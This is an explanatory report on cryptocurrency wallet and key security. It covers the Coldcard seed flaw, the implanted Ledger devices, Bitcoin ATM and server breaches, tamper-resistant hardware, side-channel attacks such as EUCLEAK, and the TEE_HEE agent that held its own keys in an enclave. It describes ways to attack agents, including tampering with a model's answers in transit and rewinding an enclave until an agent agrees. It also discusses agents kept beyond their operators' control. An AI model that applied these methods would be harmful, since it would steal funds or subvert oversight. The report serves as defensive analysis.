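### Did AI find the flaw?

Nobody has shown that the thieves used AI. Coinkite says it has to "assume" that somebody did, because its source code had always been public. But a person could have found the flaw at any time in the previous five years. Coinkite's only direct evidence comes from its own review a few weeks before the thefts, when one of the best available AI models checked the code and missed the flaw.

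After the disclosure, some users claimed that Claude Code could find the flaw in about 8 minutes and GLM-5.2 in 20, wublock reports in *Coldcard's Five-Year Vulnerability*. Nobody had independently reproduced these tests, and the users had not fully disclosed the code versions or settings. People also already knew by then that the random numbers were at fault, so a user could have told the model where to look. Even if the claims are accurate, they show only that AI could have found the flaw.

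### The altered Ledgers

On October 9, 2026, thieves emptied hundreds of wallets on the Bitcoin, Ethereum and Tron blockchains at almost the same time. Nearly all the wallets had come from CryptoBilis, an authorised Ledger reseller in South-east Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *After a $93 million crypto hardware-wallet supply chain attack*. Ledger soon found an implant in one customer's device. On October 13, it confirmed that the implant captures the 24-word recovery phrase during setup and sends it over a mobile network, according to The Block's *Ledger confirms hardware implant in CryptoBilis reseller units as MediaMarkt suspends sales* (2026).

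*Reverse Engineering a Ledger Nano X Hardware Implant* (Grand, 2026), a conference talk that predates the October thefts, gives the most detailed description of how such an implant works. The criminals had fitted a smaller battery to make room for a tiny processor, a mobile modem and an antenna. The processor monitored the connection between the secure chip and the screen, and recognised words by comparing the signals with stored shapes of the letters a to z. The modem then sent out those words. The criminals didn't need to break into the secure chip, because the chip has to send the phrase to the screen for the owner to write down.

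An altered device can pass Genuine Check, Ledger's test of whether a device is authentic, because the test examines the secure chip, which is genuine. Mark Karpelès, former head of the Mt. Gox exchange, said that his altered Ledger arrived in intact shrink wrap and passed the test, according to Help Net Security's *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft* (2026).

Ledger has confirmed the tampering but has not confirmed how much was stolen. The widely repeated figure of over $90 million came from outside researchers who traced the thefts on the blockchain. One of them, the analytics firm Bitquery, later put the losses in South-east Asia at about $102 million from 335 wallets. The Block's *Ledger expands hardware hack investigation to Germany, UAE as new cases emerge* (2026) reports that Ledger had still not confirmed a total on November 18. By then, Ledger had found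 altered devices in Berlin and was investigating reports of two more in Dubai. Bitquery attributed another $1.68 million in losses to those two cities.

### What an operator can check

An operator can add randomness that doesn't depend on the device. Coldcard's older firmware let the owner enter dice rolls, which it hashed together with its own number. Fifty private rolls of a fair die contribute at least 128 bits, enough to protect the seed from this flaw. Coinkite's current models now require the owner to supply 50 dice rolls, 128 coin flips or 65 key presses with unpredictable timing, according to the company's *Current Security Status*. The owner can check that the device included the rolls or flips by running a published script on an offline computer. This check doesn't prove that the device's own number was random, so the rolls still have to be numerous and private.

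Dice would not have helped against the Ledger implant, which copies the finished phrase from the screen. A passphrase is an extra secret that the owner combines with the seed. A strong one gives a weak Coldcard seed some protection, but an altered Ledger can capture the passphrase too, according to Coin Insider's *Ledger Warns Berlin Wallet Buyers as Hardware Tampering Probe Expands* (2026).

Device attestation, such as Ledger's Genuine Check, is more useful against counterfeits. crypto.news describes a fake Nano S Plus from a Chinese marketplace that failed the check in Ledger's real app. But its packaging had a QR code that led to a fraudulent app, so an operator should get the app from Ledger's website.

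Neither attestation nor reproducible builds would have caught the Coldcard flaw, because the mistake that created weak seeds was in the source code of Coinkite's official firmware. Attestation would have confirmed only that the devices were running that firmware. Reproducible builds only let outsiders confirm that a firmware release matches its public source code. Coinkite introduced them in version 4.0.0, the first release that Block lists as vulnerable. An operator who relies on attestation for an enclave should also find out how the attested program gets its random numbers.

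Buying from an authorised seller offers less protection than makers have suggested. Ledger had recommended buying from its own website or an authorised reseller, and CryptoBilis was authorised. Grand gave the same advice and cited the sealed body of Ledger's Nano Gen5 as evidence against tampering, but Ledger later found an altered Gen5. Krebs on Security (2018) had already reported that a researcher named Rashid had shown how a reseller could load malicious code onto a Ledger. At the time, the company was telling customers it was safe to buy from Amazon and eBay.

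Buying directly from the maker is better, since Ledger had no confirmed case of an altered device from its own website. An operator who buys several devices could open a spare and compare its circuit board with the maker's photographs, though an unaltered spare doesn't prove that the others are unaltered. Ledger also offers X-ray inspections at its factory in Vierzon, France. A device may be compromised even if no money has disappeared, because a thief can collect phrases for months before using any of them. Help Net Security reports that more than eight in ten of the emptied wallets Bitquery traced had first received funds in June or later.

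An account that needs signatures from two of three devices can survive one guessable key or one altered device, provided each device comes from a different maker. If two of the devices are Coldcards with weak seeds, a thief can guess both. Each device must also create its own key. Splitting one weak Coldcard seed into shares would not help, because a thief can guess the original seed without finding any of the shares.

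The devices should also come from different sellers. CryptoBilis was an authorised reseller for the wallet makers Trezor and OneKey too. Both dropped it after the thefts, and neither had reported altered devices or losses among its customers, according to The Block. Still, an operator who bought three brands from that shop would have given a single criminal the chance to alter all three.

Using several makers' chips inside one device is less effective, because they may all be protecting a seed that one piece of faulty software generated. This happened with the Coldcard Mk4, which protects its stored seed with three chips from different companies. Coinkite says this design kept the seed safe when Ledger's security lab attacked one of the chips with a laser.

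If the agent also has a small wallet for frequent payments, that wallet needs a key created independently of the other three. A thief who guesses that key then gets only the small balance, though the signer's spending caps won't reduce that loss.

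## Bitcoin ATMs and vehicle wallets: machines an attacker can touch

Strangers can reach a Bitcoin ATM in a shop or petrol station for years after its installation, and a truck that pays for its own fuel spends nights in unguarded car parks. Owners of both machines have to assume that somebody will eventually open the case, and engineers have developed good defences against that. But the largest documented thefts from Bitcoin ATM companies happened over the internet, through the servers the machines depend on.

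### Opening a Bitcoin ATM

A customer feeds banknotes into a Bitcoin ATM and shows it a bitcoin address. The operator's server then sends the coins from an exchange account or a hot wallet, a wallet whose key is on an online computer. Some machines also pay out cash for coins. A thief can therefore try to steal the cash in the machine or the coins the server controls.

In September 2021, the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken published an examination of the BATMtwo, a Bitcoin ATM made by General Bytes of Prague. The company was then the second-largest maker, with 22.7% of the world market, according to CoinDesk's *Kraken Reveals Security Vulnerabilities in Bitcoin ATMs* (2021). A single tubular lock protected the whole machine. Anyone who got past it could reach the cash box, computer, camera and fingerprint reader, and no alarm alerted the operator that the case was open. Kraken pointed out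 that the person who empties the cash box could tamper with the computer on the same visit.

The computer ran Android, which can lock a device to a single app, but General Bytes had not turned that setting on. Anyone who plugged in a USB keyboard could reach the full system and install other software. The BATMtwo also did not use its processor's secure boot feature, which checks the maker's digital signature on software before running it. An attacker could therefore replace the software by plugging in a cable and holding down a button while the machine started.

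A thief might not have needed to open the case. General Bytes shipped every machine with the same administrator QR code, and anyone who showed it to a machine's scanner could connect that machine to a different management server. Owners were supposed to change the code on each machine individually. Kraken bought several used machines from different sellers, found the factory code on every one, and concluded that many owners had never changed it. That is likely but not certain, since a seller may have reset a machine before selling it.

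Kraken had told General Bytes about the flaws in April 2021. General Bytes corrected its server software and alerted customers, but Kraken warned that some fixes might need new hardware. Even secure boot would not have fully protected the machines, because many processors in the same family had a flaw that let an attacker bypass it.

Makers of ordinary cash machines still have trouble with this step. SC Media's *Researcher finds 9 vulnerabilities in ATM security software* (July 2026) described flaws that Matt Burch of Atredis Partners found in CryptoPro Secure Disk, a disk-encryption product that some manufacturers use. The product stored key material on the disk it was protecting, and its check for encryption was so superficial that an attacker could get a machine to accept an unencrypted disk. Diebold Nixdorf, a large manufacturer that uses parts of the product, says the flaws add little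 or no risk to its machines in practice, though it concedes that two could apply under certain conditions.

### The route through the management server

On the night of March 17, 2023, an attacker stole at least 56 bitcoin from General Bytes' customers without touching a machine, by going through the Crypto Application Server, the software that operators use to manage their machines. The stolen bitcoin was worth $1.5 million (ATM Marketplace, *Hackers steal $1.5M from General Bytes Bitcoin ATMs*, 2023).

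General Bytes' *Security Incident March 17-18th 2023* describes how the attacker ran his own program on the server. The machines uploaded videos to the server through an interface. The attacker searched the internet addresses of Digital Ocean, the hosting company General Bytes recommended, for servers with this interface open. He then uploaded a program instead of a video, and the server ran it because it automatically started any program that appeared in a certain folder.

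From there, his program could read the server's database and decrypt the API keys that the server used to send instructions to hot wallets and exchanges. Those keys gave him the same control over the funds as the private keys would have. He could also turn off users' two-factor authentication, and he deleted logs to hide what he had done.

The attack also exposed some customers. Older versions of the machines' software recorded any private key that a customer scanned by mistake, for example from a paper wallet (a key printed on paper). General Bytes later identified an address that the attacker had used to take coins from one such wallet. The company also told operators to check where their machines sent the coins that customers sold, because the attacker might have substituted his own address. An operator who replaced every key but skipped this check could have kept losing money.

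General Bytes (2023) released a fix within 15 hours. The flaw had been in the software since version 20210401, so it was probably almost two years old, and several security audits had missed it. Attackers had robbed operators by a different route in 2022. According to Sophos, they used the server's setup screens to add an administrator account to systems already in use.

After the 2023 theft, General Bytes closed the cloud service on which it ran servers for many operators. It argued that nobody can secure a system shared by several operators when some of them are dishonest. That claim is too strong, since banks and exchanges run shared systems all the time. A shared server lets one break-in reach many operators' money, but the attacker also broke into servers that operators ran themselves, so moving everyone to separate servers would not have prevented the theft.

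The advice to put the machines and the server on a virtual private network (VPN) was a more useful change, since a VPN hides the server from strangers on the internet. Each machine must then store a credential for joining the network. A thief who opens a poorly protected case could copy the credential and reach the server by posing as an ATM. With a VPN, the lock and boot checks that Kraken criticised therefore also help protect the server.

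### Thefts in 2026

Three years later, on March 23, 2026, Bitcoin Depot, the largest operator in the United States, detected a break-in to its systems. According to the company's regulatory filing, quoted in The Record's *Cryptocurrency ATM giant Bitcoin Depot reports $3.6 million stolen in cyberattack*, the intruder got control of credentials for its settlement accounts and transferred about 50.9 bitcoin, worth $3.665 million. The company had more than 25,000 machines and partner locations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bitcoin Depot Reports $3.6m Crypto Theft After System Breach*. Bitcoin Depot says the intruder got no further than its corporate systems.

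ZachXBT, an investigator who traces thefts on public ledgers, dates the transfers to March 20. If he is right, the company took three days to notice. Protos' *Bitcoin Depot didn’t spot 50 BTC hack for three days, report* (2026) reports that he counted 54.45 bitcoin, 3.55 more than the company reported, and suggested that the difference might have come from employees' personal accounts. The company's figure is the safer one for its own loss, because the filing did not list the theft addresses and he had to find them himself. His date is easier to trust because the ledger records when each transfer happened.

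Bitcoin Depot filed for bankruptcy on May 18. *If Someone Tells You to Use a Bitcoin ATM* (2026), a newsletter article by a former investigator of digital currency crime, quotes the chief executive blaming new state laws that limited or banned the machines. The theft was probably not the main reason, since the stolen coins were worth about 0.6% of the company's 2025 revenue of $615 million.

In November 2026, thieves exploited a flaw in BTCPay Server, software that shops run to accept cryptocurrency, and took bitcoin and litecoin from its hot wallets. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit BTCPay Server Flaw to Steal Bitcoin and Litecoin* (2026) reports that the flaw affected version 2.4.1 and earlier. As with General Bytes, the thieves used the server's own software to reach money that the server could spend.

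In "jackpotting", a physical attack on ordinary cash machines, criminals open a machine and install software that makes it pay out its cash. Greig (2026), in *Five plead guilty in latest federal ATM jackpotting case*, reports that the FBI counted over 700 incidents in 2025, with losses of more than $20 million. The average loss was a little under $30,000, and the Bitcoin Depot theft was more than 120 times that. Jackpotting also requires criminals to turn up in person. The five men in Greig's report failed in two Kansas towns, set off alarms, appeared on surveillance cameras and were arrested within days.

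### Trucks and cars that pay

A vehicle wallet is harder to guard than an ATM because the vehicle moves and often stands unattended. In its 2019 pilot, Daimler Trucks put the signing key in a cryptographic processor inside the Truck Data Center, the unit that handles the truck's communications. Daimler Truck's *Pilot project* (2019) says neither Daimler, its suppliers nor the haulage company knew the secret part of the key. The truck signed each payment with it, which tied the payment to that vehicle.

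The first payment was for electric charging, in digital euros issued by Commerzbank. Daimler connected the relevant components instead of using a complete truck, so Commerzbank (2019) describes a payment between a charging point and a "truck system". Daimler claimed that the design would make fuel-card fraud practically impossible. The pilot showed that the payment worked, but Daimler's announcement describes no attempt to attack the processor.

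In a later trial with Shell, trucks authorised fuel purchases at real filling stations. The head of the project, quoted by Automotive World, said the 2019 tests had taken place in "a sort of laboratory conditions". In the Shell trial, the pump started only if the truck's GPS position matched the station's, according to Mobility Outlook's *Mercedes-Benz Trucks, Shell Trial Digital Fuel Payments*. This check stops a criminal from using a truck's identity at a station far from the truck. It would not stop somebody who had stolen the truck, and may not stop somebody who can falsify its reported position.

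Of the newer systems, Pairpoint, which grew out of a Vodafone project, has the most clearly described hardware. According to Mastercard, one of its partners, it ties a vehicle's identity to a SIM card built into the vehicle. Saunders (2025), in *Pairpoint*, describes the SIM as the secure platform for payments between machines. A SIM contains a chip designed to keep secrets from the person holding it, which makes it a sensible place for a key, but neither company presents an attack test of the vehicle system.

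Other projects put the key elsewhere or leave its location unclear. Robo.ai, which showed a car with its own wallet in 2025, relies on Changer.ae, a regulated custodian in the United Arab Emirates, according to Identity Week. If the custodian holds the key, a thief gains little by taking the car apart but may be able to use the credential the car presents to the custodian. Digital Today reports that a robot called Bits paid for its own charging in USDC but doesn't explain where the robot's key was.

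### Evidence, resistance and response

Engineers divide protection against physical tampering into three kinds. Tamper evidence, such as a seal that tears, lets the owner see afterwards that somebody has opened the device. Tamper resistance, such as a steel case or hard resin over the circuits, makes the device slower and more expensive to open. Tamper response means the device detects the attempt and acts, usually by erasing its keys.

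Tamper evidence is useful only if somebody checks for it and the thief cannot replace it. The altered Ledgers, for example, arrived in intact shrink wrap. If a machine is unattended, a thief can also empty the account long before the next inspection. Tamper resistance slows the thief down, which helps if an alarm brings somebody to the machine. Of the three, only tamper response can protect a key when nobody is coming.

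FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware and software published in 2019, sets four levels of security. The physical requirements for a typical hardware module rise as follows:

| Level | Physical protection | Result when a thief attacks the case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts | The thief gets in, possibly without leaving a trace |
| 2 | An opaque case with tamper-evident seals or coatings, or pick-resistant locks | The thief gets in but should leave marks |
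| 3 | A strong case, with circuits that erase unprotected keys if somebody opens a cover or door | Opening the cover erases the keys, though careful drilling elsewhere may not |
| 4 | A detection layer around the whole module, plus active defences against abnormal voltage and temperature | Breaking in from any direction erases the keys |

The levels also cover matters such as how operators log in, and a product's overall level is the lowest it achieves in any area. The BATMtwo's case had no alarm, so it could not have met the physical requirements of Level 3.

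The detection layer at Level 4 is usually a mesh of fine conducting tracks, folded around the circuit board and set in resin. A small current runs through the tracks. A drill that breaks one track or joins two changes the current, and a monitoring circuit then erases the master key by cutting power to the memory that holds it. The master key encrypts the module's other keys, so they can stay in ordinary storage, and erasing the master key's few dozen bytes makes them all useless.

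The monitoring circuit has to work while the machine is unplugged, so it runs on a battery. It also has to measure the temperature, because memory chips keep their contents for longer when they are very cold. Otherwise, a thief could freeze the module, cut the mesh and read the key before it faded. A well-designed module erases its key as soon as it gets too cold.

A high rating for the case does not cover every program that runs inside it. In 1998, IBM's 4758, a security card for servers, reached Level 4 under an earlier version of the standard. Three years later, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge showed how a dishonest bank employee could get keys out of it without cutting the mesh, by sending a series of permitted commands to IBM's banking software. Bitcoin ATM operators have the same problem, since a perfect mesh around the server's keys would not have stopped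 the General Bytes attacker from instructing the server to send coins.

### Secure chips and keys rebuilt from silicon

A full mesh is expensive and bulky, so most small devices rely on a secure chip, also called a secure element. Bank cards, SIM cards and Ledger's wallets contain one. Its built-in defences include metal layers over the circuits, encrypted memory, and sensors for light and unusual voltages. ABI Research reports that carmakers use secure chips for charging, digital door keys and payments, and that Chinese manufacturers are adopting them fastest.

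A secure chip stores its key permanently, and a well-equipped laboratory may be able to read it from the memory while the chip is switched off. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, avoids this by rebuilding the key whenever the chip starts, using tiny differences between transistors that the factory cannot control. In one common type, the chip reads memory cells as it powers on. Each cell settles at 0 or 1, and most settle the same way every time, in a pattern that differs from chip to chip.

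A few cells change from one start to the next, and a key with even one wrong bit is useless, so the chip stores correction data. Suppose one bit of the key is 1, and the chip repeats it five times, as 11111. If five of its cells start as 01101, the chip compares the two strings and stores a 1 wherever they differ, which gives 10010. At the next start, one cell has changed and the pattern is 01001. The chip compares this with the stored 10010 in the same way and gets 11011. Most of the digits are 1, so the chip recovers the key bit as 1.

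The stored 10010 does not reveal the key bit to someone who cannot predict the cells. A real chip repeats this for hundreds of bits, using more efficient codes. It can then encrypt a wallet's private key with the rebuilt key, making the encrypted copy useless on any other chip.

Despite the name, a physically unclonable function can be cloned. In 2013, Clemens Helfmeier and colleagues in Berlin read the start-up pattern of one chip's memory and altered a second chip to produce the same pattern. This took specialised laboratory equipment, so a thief is unlikely to try it on a parking meter. A more practical attack is to target the key while the chip is using it, when the key is present inside the chip.

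### Glitches and measurements

Fault injection makes a chip miscalculate at a moment that helps an attacker. Secure boot depends on an instruction that amounts to "if the signature is wrong, stop". An attacker can cut the chip's voltage for a few billionths of a second, or hit it with an electromagnetic pulse or a laser, just as it reaches that instruction. If the chip skips the instruction, it runs the attacker's software. Getting the timing right may take thousands of attempts, but a computer can automate them. Designers counter this by making the chip check the signature twice, adding random delays and fitting sensors that detect the disturbance.

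An attacker can work out a key by measuring a chip's power use while it runs normally, because power use varies slightly with the numbers the chip is handling. The attacker records the power during many operations, then calculates how it should have varied for each possible value of one small piece of the key. The correct value fits the recordings best. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try, but if the attacker can test one byte at a time, there are only 256 possibilities for each of 16 bytes, or 4,096 in total.

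A close relative of this attack reads the chip's faint radio emissions. In September 2024, Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, published an attack called EUCLEAK on secure chips made by Infineon. He demonstrated it on a YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to log in to websites. It signs with ECDSA, the method that ordinary Ethereum accounts use. For each signature, the chip picks a new secret number *k* and calculates

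*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k*

where *h* is the hash of the message, *d* is the private key, and *r* and *s* are the two numbers that make up the signature. All the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed large number. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r*

Infineon's software took slightly longer to divide by some values of *k* than others. Roche opened the device, held a probe over the chip for a few minutes while it signed, and worked out *k* from the recordings. The equipment cost roughly $11,000. A thief would also need considerable expertise, the device itself and a way to make it sign. But the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-assurance certification reviews, so a certificate doesn't prove that a chip can withstand such an attack. When testing under FIPS 140-3 began, NIST had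 not yet approved any method for measuring resistance to power and emission attacks.

The equipment is reusable, so its price matters less to a thief with many targets. If every truck in a fleet has its own key and holds $200, the thief has to break into 55 trucks to recover the $11,000. If all the trucks share one key, as the BATMtwo machines shared an administrator code, he needs to break into only one. Servers in guarded buildings are also vulnerable to physical attacks, since researchers have read enclave secrets from the wiring between processor and memory.

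### When erasing the key loses the money

When a device erases a key to keep it from a thief, the owner loses that copy too. If no other copy exists, the coins stay at their address on the public ledger and nobody can ever move them. A flat battery, freezing temperatures in a car park or a hard knock on the road may trigger the same erasure as a thief's drill, and a vandal could trigger it on purpose.

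Daimler's wallet had less of this problem because its digital euros, unlike bitcoin, had an issuer. They were a claim on Commerzbank, which could in principle have checked its records and replaced the money.

The simplest protection is a backup of the key, kept somewhere else. But a thief could steal the backup instead, and it may be in a desk drawer, without the mesh that protects the original. The owner can split the backup into three shares, so that a thief would need two of them, or keep it in a second module as secure as the first. If the device erases its key, the owner should use the backup once, to move the money to a new key, in case a thief got the old one before it was erased.

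An owner with a smart-contract account doesn't need a copy of the machine's key if the machine holds only a session key. If that key is erased, the owner issues a new one and pays only for a repair visit. An owner with an ordinary bitcoin wallet can get much the same result by setting it up to accept a signature from either the machine's key or the owner's.

Small balances limit the loss when a vehicle's keys have no backup. Suppose a company runs 1,000 vehicles, and false alarms erase the keys of 1% of them each year. The company loses $2,000 a year if each vehicle holds $200, and $50,000 if each holds $5,000. Small wallets need frequent refills, though, and a thief who controls a vehicle that can request unlimited refills can drain the main account. The refills therefore need spending caps that the vehicle cannot change.

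All these remedies except small balances let somebody other than the machine spend its money. That suits the owner of an ATM or a truck, but it would not suit an agent whose makers have promised that nobody else can use its account. Such an agent has to either risk losing all its money when its hardware fails or find a way to recover its key that no person controls.

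## TEE_HEE: an agent whose makers gave up its keys

On October 29, 2024, team members from Nous Research, an AI company, and from Teleport and Flashbots, two blockchain software groups, released TEE_HEE, an AI agent that posted on X and could send and receive ether. They ran it in an enclave and tried to prove that they could not post or make payments in its name. If the hardware worked as intended, they locked themselves out of its X account for a week. But people could still influence the agent's decisions, and its makers could switch it off.

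### The person behind the agent

One of the agents that prompted the experiment was Truth Terminal, a chatbot by the artist Andy Ayrey. Fans launched a token named after its jokes, and the token's value peaked at $1 billion. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) write in *Trustless Autonomy* that Truth Terminal managed its own X account and wallet. Nous Research says in its announcement of TEE_HEE that a person had to copy the chatbot's replies and post them by hand. Nous Research was promoting its own agent, but its version is more specific. Truth Terminal's followers could not check either version.

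The announcement calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after a chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside. An operator who has kept a copy of the passwords can also capture the agent by taking back control of money or accounts that others believe only the agent can use.

TEE_HEE's makers therefore aimed for exclusive ownership, in which the agent's enclave alone can use a key or account and its operator cannot.

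### Sealing the wallet and the X account

Giving the agent sole control of its Ethereum wallet was the easy part, because the makers had no earlier copy of the private key to destroy. The agent's program generated the key inside an enclave built with Intel TDX, which protects an entire virtual machine, and never sent it to an outside service.

The X account already had a password that people knew. The program opened a web browser inside the enclave and prompted the makers for the address and password of an email account at Cock.li. It checked that the email account had no recovery options, then changed its password to one it had just generated. It then logged in to X, set a new password there too, and linked the X account to that email address so that the makers could not reset the X password by email.

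The program then removed any phone number and connected apps from the X account and ended all other login sessions, because anyone already logged in might otherwise have been able to keep posting. Finally, it obtained a token for posting through X's programming interface, and the agent began to post every 30 minutes.

These steps locked out the makers but not the companies that ran the accounts. X could still suspend the account or give it to someone else. An administrator at Cock.li might be able to get into the mailbox and use it to reset the X password. Nous Research suggests that platforms could close this gap by running part of their login systems in enclaves.

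It also mentions a simpler method, in which the agent signs each post with its Ethereum key and followers ignore any post without a valid signature. The makers could then have kept the X password without being able to forge a signed post. But they could still have deleted the agent's posts, and few followers would check signatures.

### What an outsider can check

The program produced its quote, the hardware's signed statement about the code, immediately after the password change. The quote included the name of the X account. Anyone who reads the program can confirm that it takes over the account before issuing the quote. If the makers had run an altered version that skipped the takeover, the quote would have contained a different code hash.

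Nous Research lists four main fields:

| Field | Contents | What an outsider compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | A hash of the virtual machine's image and start-up settings | A hash calculated from the published image |
| User report data | Information chosen by the program, here the X account's name | The account whose posts they are reading |
| Hardware configuration | The version of the machine's basic software | Versions known to be secure |
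| Signature chain | Signatures that lead back to the chip's maker | Intel's public key |

The first row is simplified. Phala's *truth of AI Agent*, an article from the company whose Dstack software ran the virtual machine, explains that the quote also has four registers for recording how the machine started. One of them, RTMR3, identifies the agent's program. It begins as 48 bytes of zeros, and each new entry changes it:

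new value = SHA-384(old value followed by the entry)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Each value depends on all the earlier entries, so nobody can remove or reorder an entry without changing the result. TEE_HEE's machine recorded three hashes, one each for its file system, a settings file and a certificate. Phala repeated the calculation with these entries and got the value in the quote.

The settings file named the program to run, but it also contained API keys, so Phala could not publish it. Phala produced a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates a fact about secret data without revealing the data. The proof shows that the file has the hash in the quote and contains a line naming TEE_HEE's public program.

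The proof checks only one line of the file. The rest contains start-up settings, and a file of this kind can also start a second program. An outsider would have to trust that nothing in the hidden part gave the makers a way in.

Nous Research overstates what was possible at launch when it claims that anybody can download the code, reproduce the measurement and compare it with the quote. Phala admits that nobody could yet rebuild its base image exactly from source code, though outsiders could download the finished image and inspect it. In the quote Phala prints, two of the three registers that should identify the operating system's core contain only zeros, and the article gives no reason for this.

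As with Coldcard's firmware, a match shows only which code is running. *Evidence bundle*, an audit page for another program in an enclave, automatically checks that the running code is the public code, but a person must still judge whether the code does what its developers claim. A quote is also only as trustworthy as the hardware that signs it. Researchers have since forged quotes and found flaws in Dstack, and Flashbots' *Explore alternative TEE designs* acknowledges a need for far better security than today's commercial enclaves provide.

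### What stayed with people

TEE_HEE's memory and main program were inside the enclave, but its language model was not. For each decision, the program sent a query to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to language models. Nous Research acknowledges that it trusted OpenRouter to handle these queries faithfully. A dishonest OpenRouter employee could have replaced the model's answer with an instruction to pay a stranger. The enclave would have treated that instruction as the agent's own decision, and its attestation quote would still have been valid.

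The makers could have removed this dependence on an outside model by running a smaller one on graphics chips with enclave protection, with a modest loss of speed. Hu and colleagues point out that the provider of an outside model can also stop an agent instantly by banning its account or withdrawing the model.

The makers could not log in to the virtual machine, but they could still stop it, and TEE_HEE ran on only one machine.

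A host may also be able to rewind an agent. Allen and colleagues describe an attack in which the host interrupts an enclave, restores an earlier saved state and gives it different information the second time. If an agent refused to invest in the host's token, the host could restore its memory from before the refusal and try another argument, repeating this until the agent agreed. The host never learns the key, and every signature comes from the genuine program.

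Rewinding cannot reverse a payment already recorded on the blockchain. To detect rewinding, several enclaves can keep a shared count of each other's updates, or the agent can record its latest state on a blockchain. Allen and colleagues warn that developers often implement the blockchain method incorrectly, and that a correct implementation may be much slower.

Their survey also separates two meanings of autonomy. "Intelligence autonomy" means acting on one's own perception and learning instead of following fixed rules. "Execution autonomy" means that outsiders cannot tamper with a program or shut it down. Most language-model agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but little execution autonomy, since an administrator can turn off the server. A wallet lets an agent make payments without asking a person each time, but it adds neither kind of autonomy.

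TEE_HEE had more execution autonomy than an ordinary agent because its makers could not edit the running program, although it could still be switched off. Its intelligence autonomy depended on a model running on somebody else's computers. Nous Research calls an agent without an attestation of exclusive ownership "just a sophisticated puppet", but an agent with a valid one can still be a puppet if somebody else controls the model's answers or decides what the agent reads.

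### The release after seven days

The makers gave up control of the account for only the first seven days after launch. The program was then to print the "account credentials" to a debug log, which would let them take back the account or transfer it to a new AI agent.

It is unclear whether the Ethereum key was among these credentials, and only the program's source code could settle the question. The announcement describes the release as a way to recover "the account", in a passage about X, and says elsewhere that the private key never leaves the enclave. The program therefore probably released the email and X passwords but kept the Ethereum key. However, *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), a later paper on agents with cryptographic identities, describes the X and Ethereum credentials together and then mentions a "timed-release recovery window", which could suggest that both were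 released.

If the program released the key, then after a week the makers could have taken the ether people had sent to the agent. If it did not, the ether probably became unreachable once the machine stopped for good, unless the agent had already sent it elsewhere.

The timer also had weaknesses as a recovery method. The enclave had to release the passwords, so a hardware failure on the third day could have lost the X account permanently. Anyone who can read a debug log can read the passwords in it, but the program could have encrypted them so that only the makers could read them. A timer needs a clock that the host cannot move forward, and Nous Research does not explain where TEE_HEE got the time.

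### Could separate key holders do the same?

Nous Research claims that exclusive ownership is possible only with enclaves. It rules out three cryptographic methods: computing on encrypted data, zero-knowledge proofs, and multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their secrets.

The claim is too strong for the Ethereum key. Under a split-key design like the Ethereum forum's, five independent organisations could each hold a share of the key, with any three needed to sign. Each organisation could check payments against its own copy of the agent. The developer would hold no share and so could not make payments as the agent.

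*Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024), a paper on wallets that restrict their owners, says in a footnote that multi-party computation can in principle do the same job as an enclave, "although less practically". It would be very hard to do for an X password, because X expects one browser to send the whole password. The organisations would have to log in together without any of them seeing it.

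Neither method keeps everybody away from the money. Three of the five organisations could secretly agree to take it, and no quote can prove to an outsider that they are independent. With an enclave, the outsider has to trust Intel's design and the security of the building. An agent with a lot of money could use both methods by putting each share in an enclave from a different manufacturer.

### Keys that their owners cannot freely use

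TEE_HEE's key is an example of key encumbrance, in which a program controls a private key and enforces rules about who may use it. Austgen and colleagues built a general version, called Liquefaction, on Oasis Sapphire, a blockchain that runs inside enclaves. They built it partly to show how many systems wrongly assume that each blockchain address belongs to one person.

Some projects, for example, give early supporters tokens that they cannot transfer for a year. A supporter who keeps the key in Liquefaction can sell control of the tokens immediately, although the tokens stay at the same address. A voter can rent out a vote in the same way, and the buyer knows that the voter cannot secretly change it.

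The rules are a function, Γ(*P*, *m*, *st*). It equals 1 if person *P* may get a signature on message *m* in the current circumstances *st*, and 0 if not. For a payment, the answer is 1 only if *P*'s access has not expired and

amount already spent + amount requested ≤ *P*'s allocation

Suppose a wallet holds 15 ether, of which Alice controls 5 for a week and Bob controls 10. If Alice has spent 3 and asks to spend 3 more, the wallet blocks the payment because the total of 6 would exceed her allocation.

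Someone with temporary access to a wallet could obtain a signature before the access expires and use it afterwards. Liquefaction signs only transactions with the Ethereum account's current counter value, so a person whose access has ended can send at most one leftover transaction. Sealing an existing wallet in an enclave is riskier, because the operator may already have signed payments or copied the key. Creating the key inside the enclave avoids both problems.

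Some applications need to rule out encumbered keys. For these, Austgen and colleagues recommend Complete Knowledge, a proof that one party knows a key directly and can use it without restrictions. A voting system could require this proof to make votes harder to rent.

This is the reverse of what TEE_HEE's makers wanted to prove. An operator who produced such a proof for an agent's key would show that the agent did not have exclusive ownership. But the lack of a proof doesn't show that the agent does have it, since the operator could know the key without saying so.

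### Whoever approves the update can take the money

TEE_HEE's makers said they could not modify the running agent. That is manageable for a one-week experiment, but an agent that runs for years needs repairs, and each new version has a new hash. If the enclave releases the key only to the original program, the repaired version cannot spend the money. A long-lived agent therefore usually needs somebody authorized to approve new versions.

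That person could approve a harmful version, such as one that sends all the money to their own address, as could somebody who can change the approved hash for Coinbase's wallets. The quote would correctly identify the new code, but the money might be gone before anybody read it.

In Liquefaction's model, one function, Γ, sets the access rules, and a second, β, determines who may change them. If Γ refuses someone a payment but β lets them replace Γ, they can change the rules and ask again. Liquefaction therefore prevents people from revoking access that somebody else holds or giving away access they do not have.

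An outsider also needs to know whether the operator can change anything else the agent relies on, such as its standing instructions, memory or choice of model, without changing the code hash. If so, the operator may be able to change the agent's behavior without updating its code.

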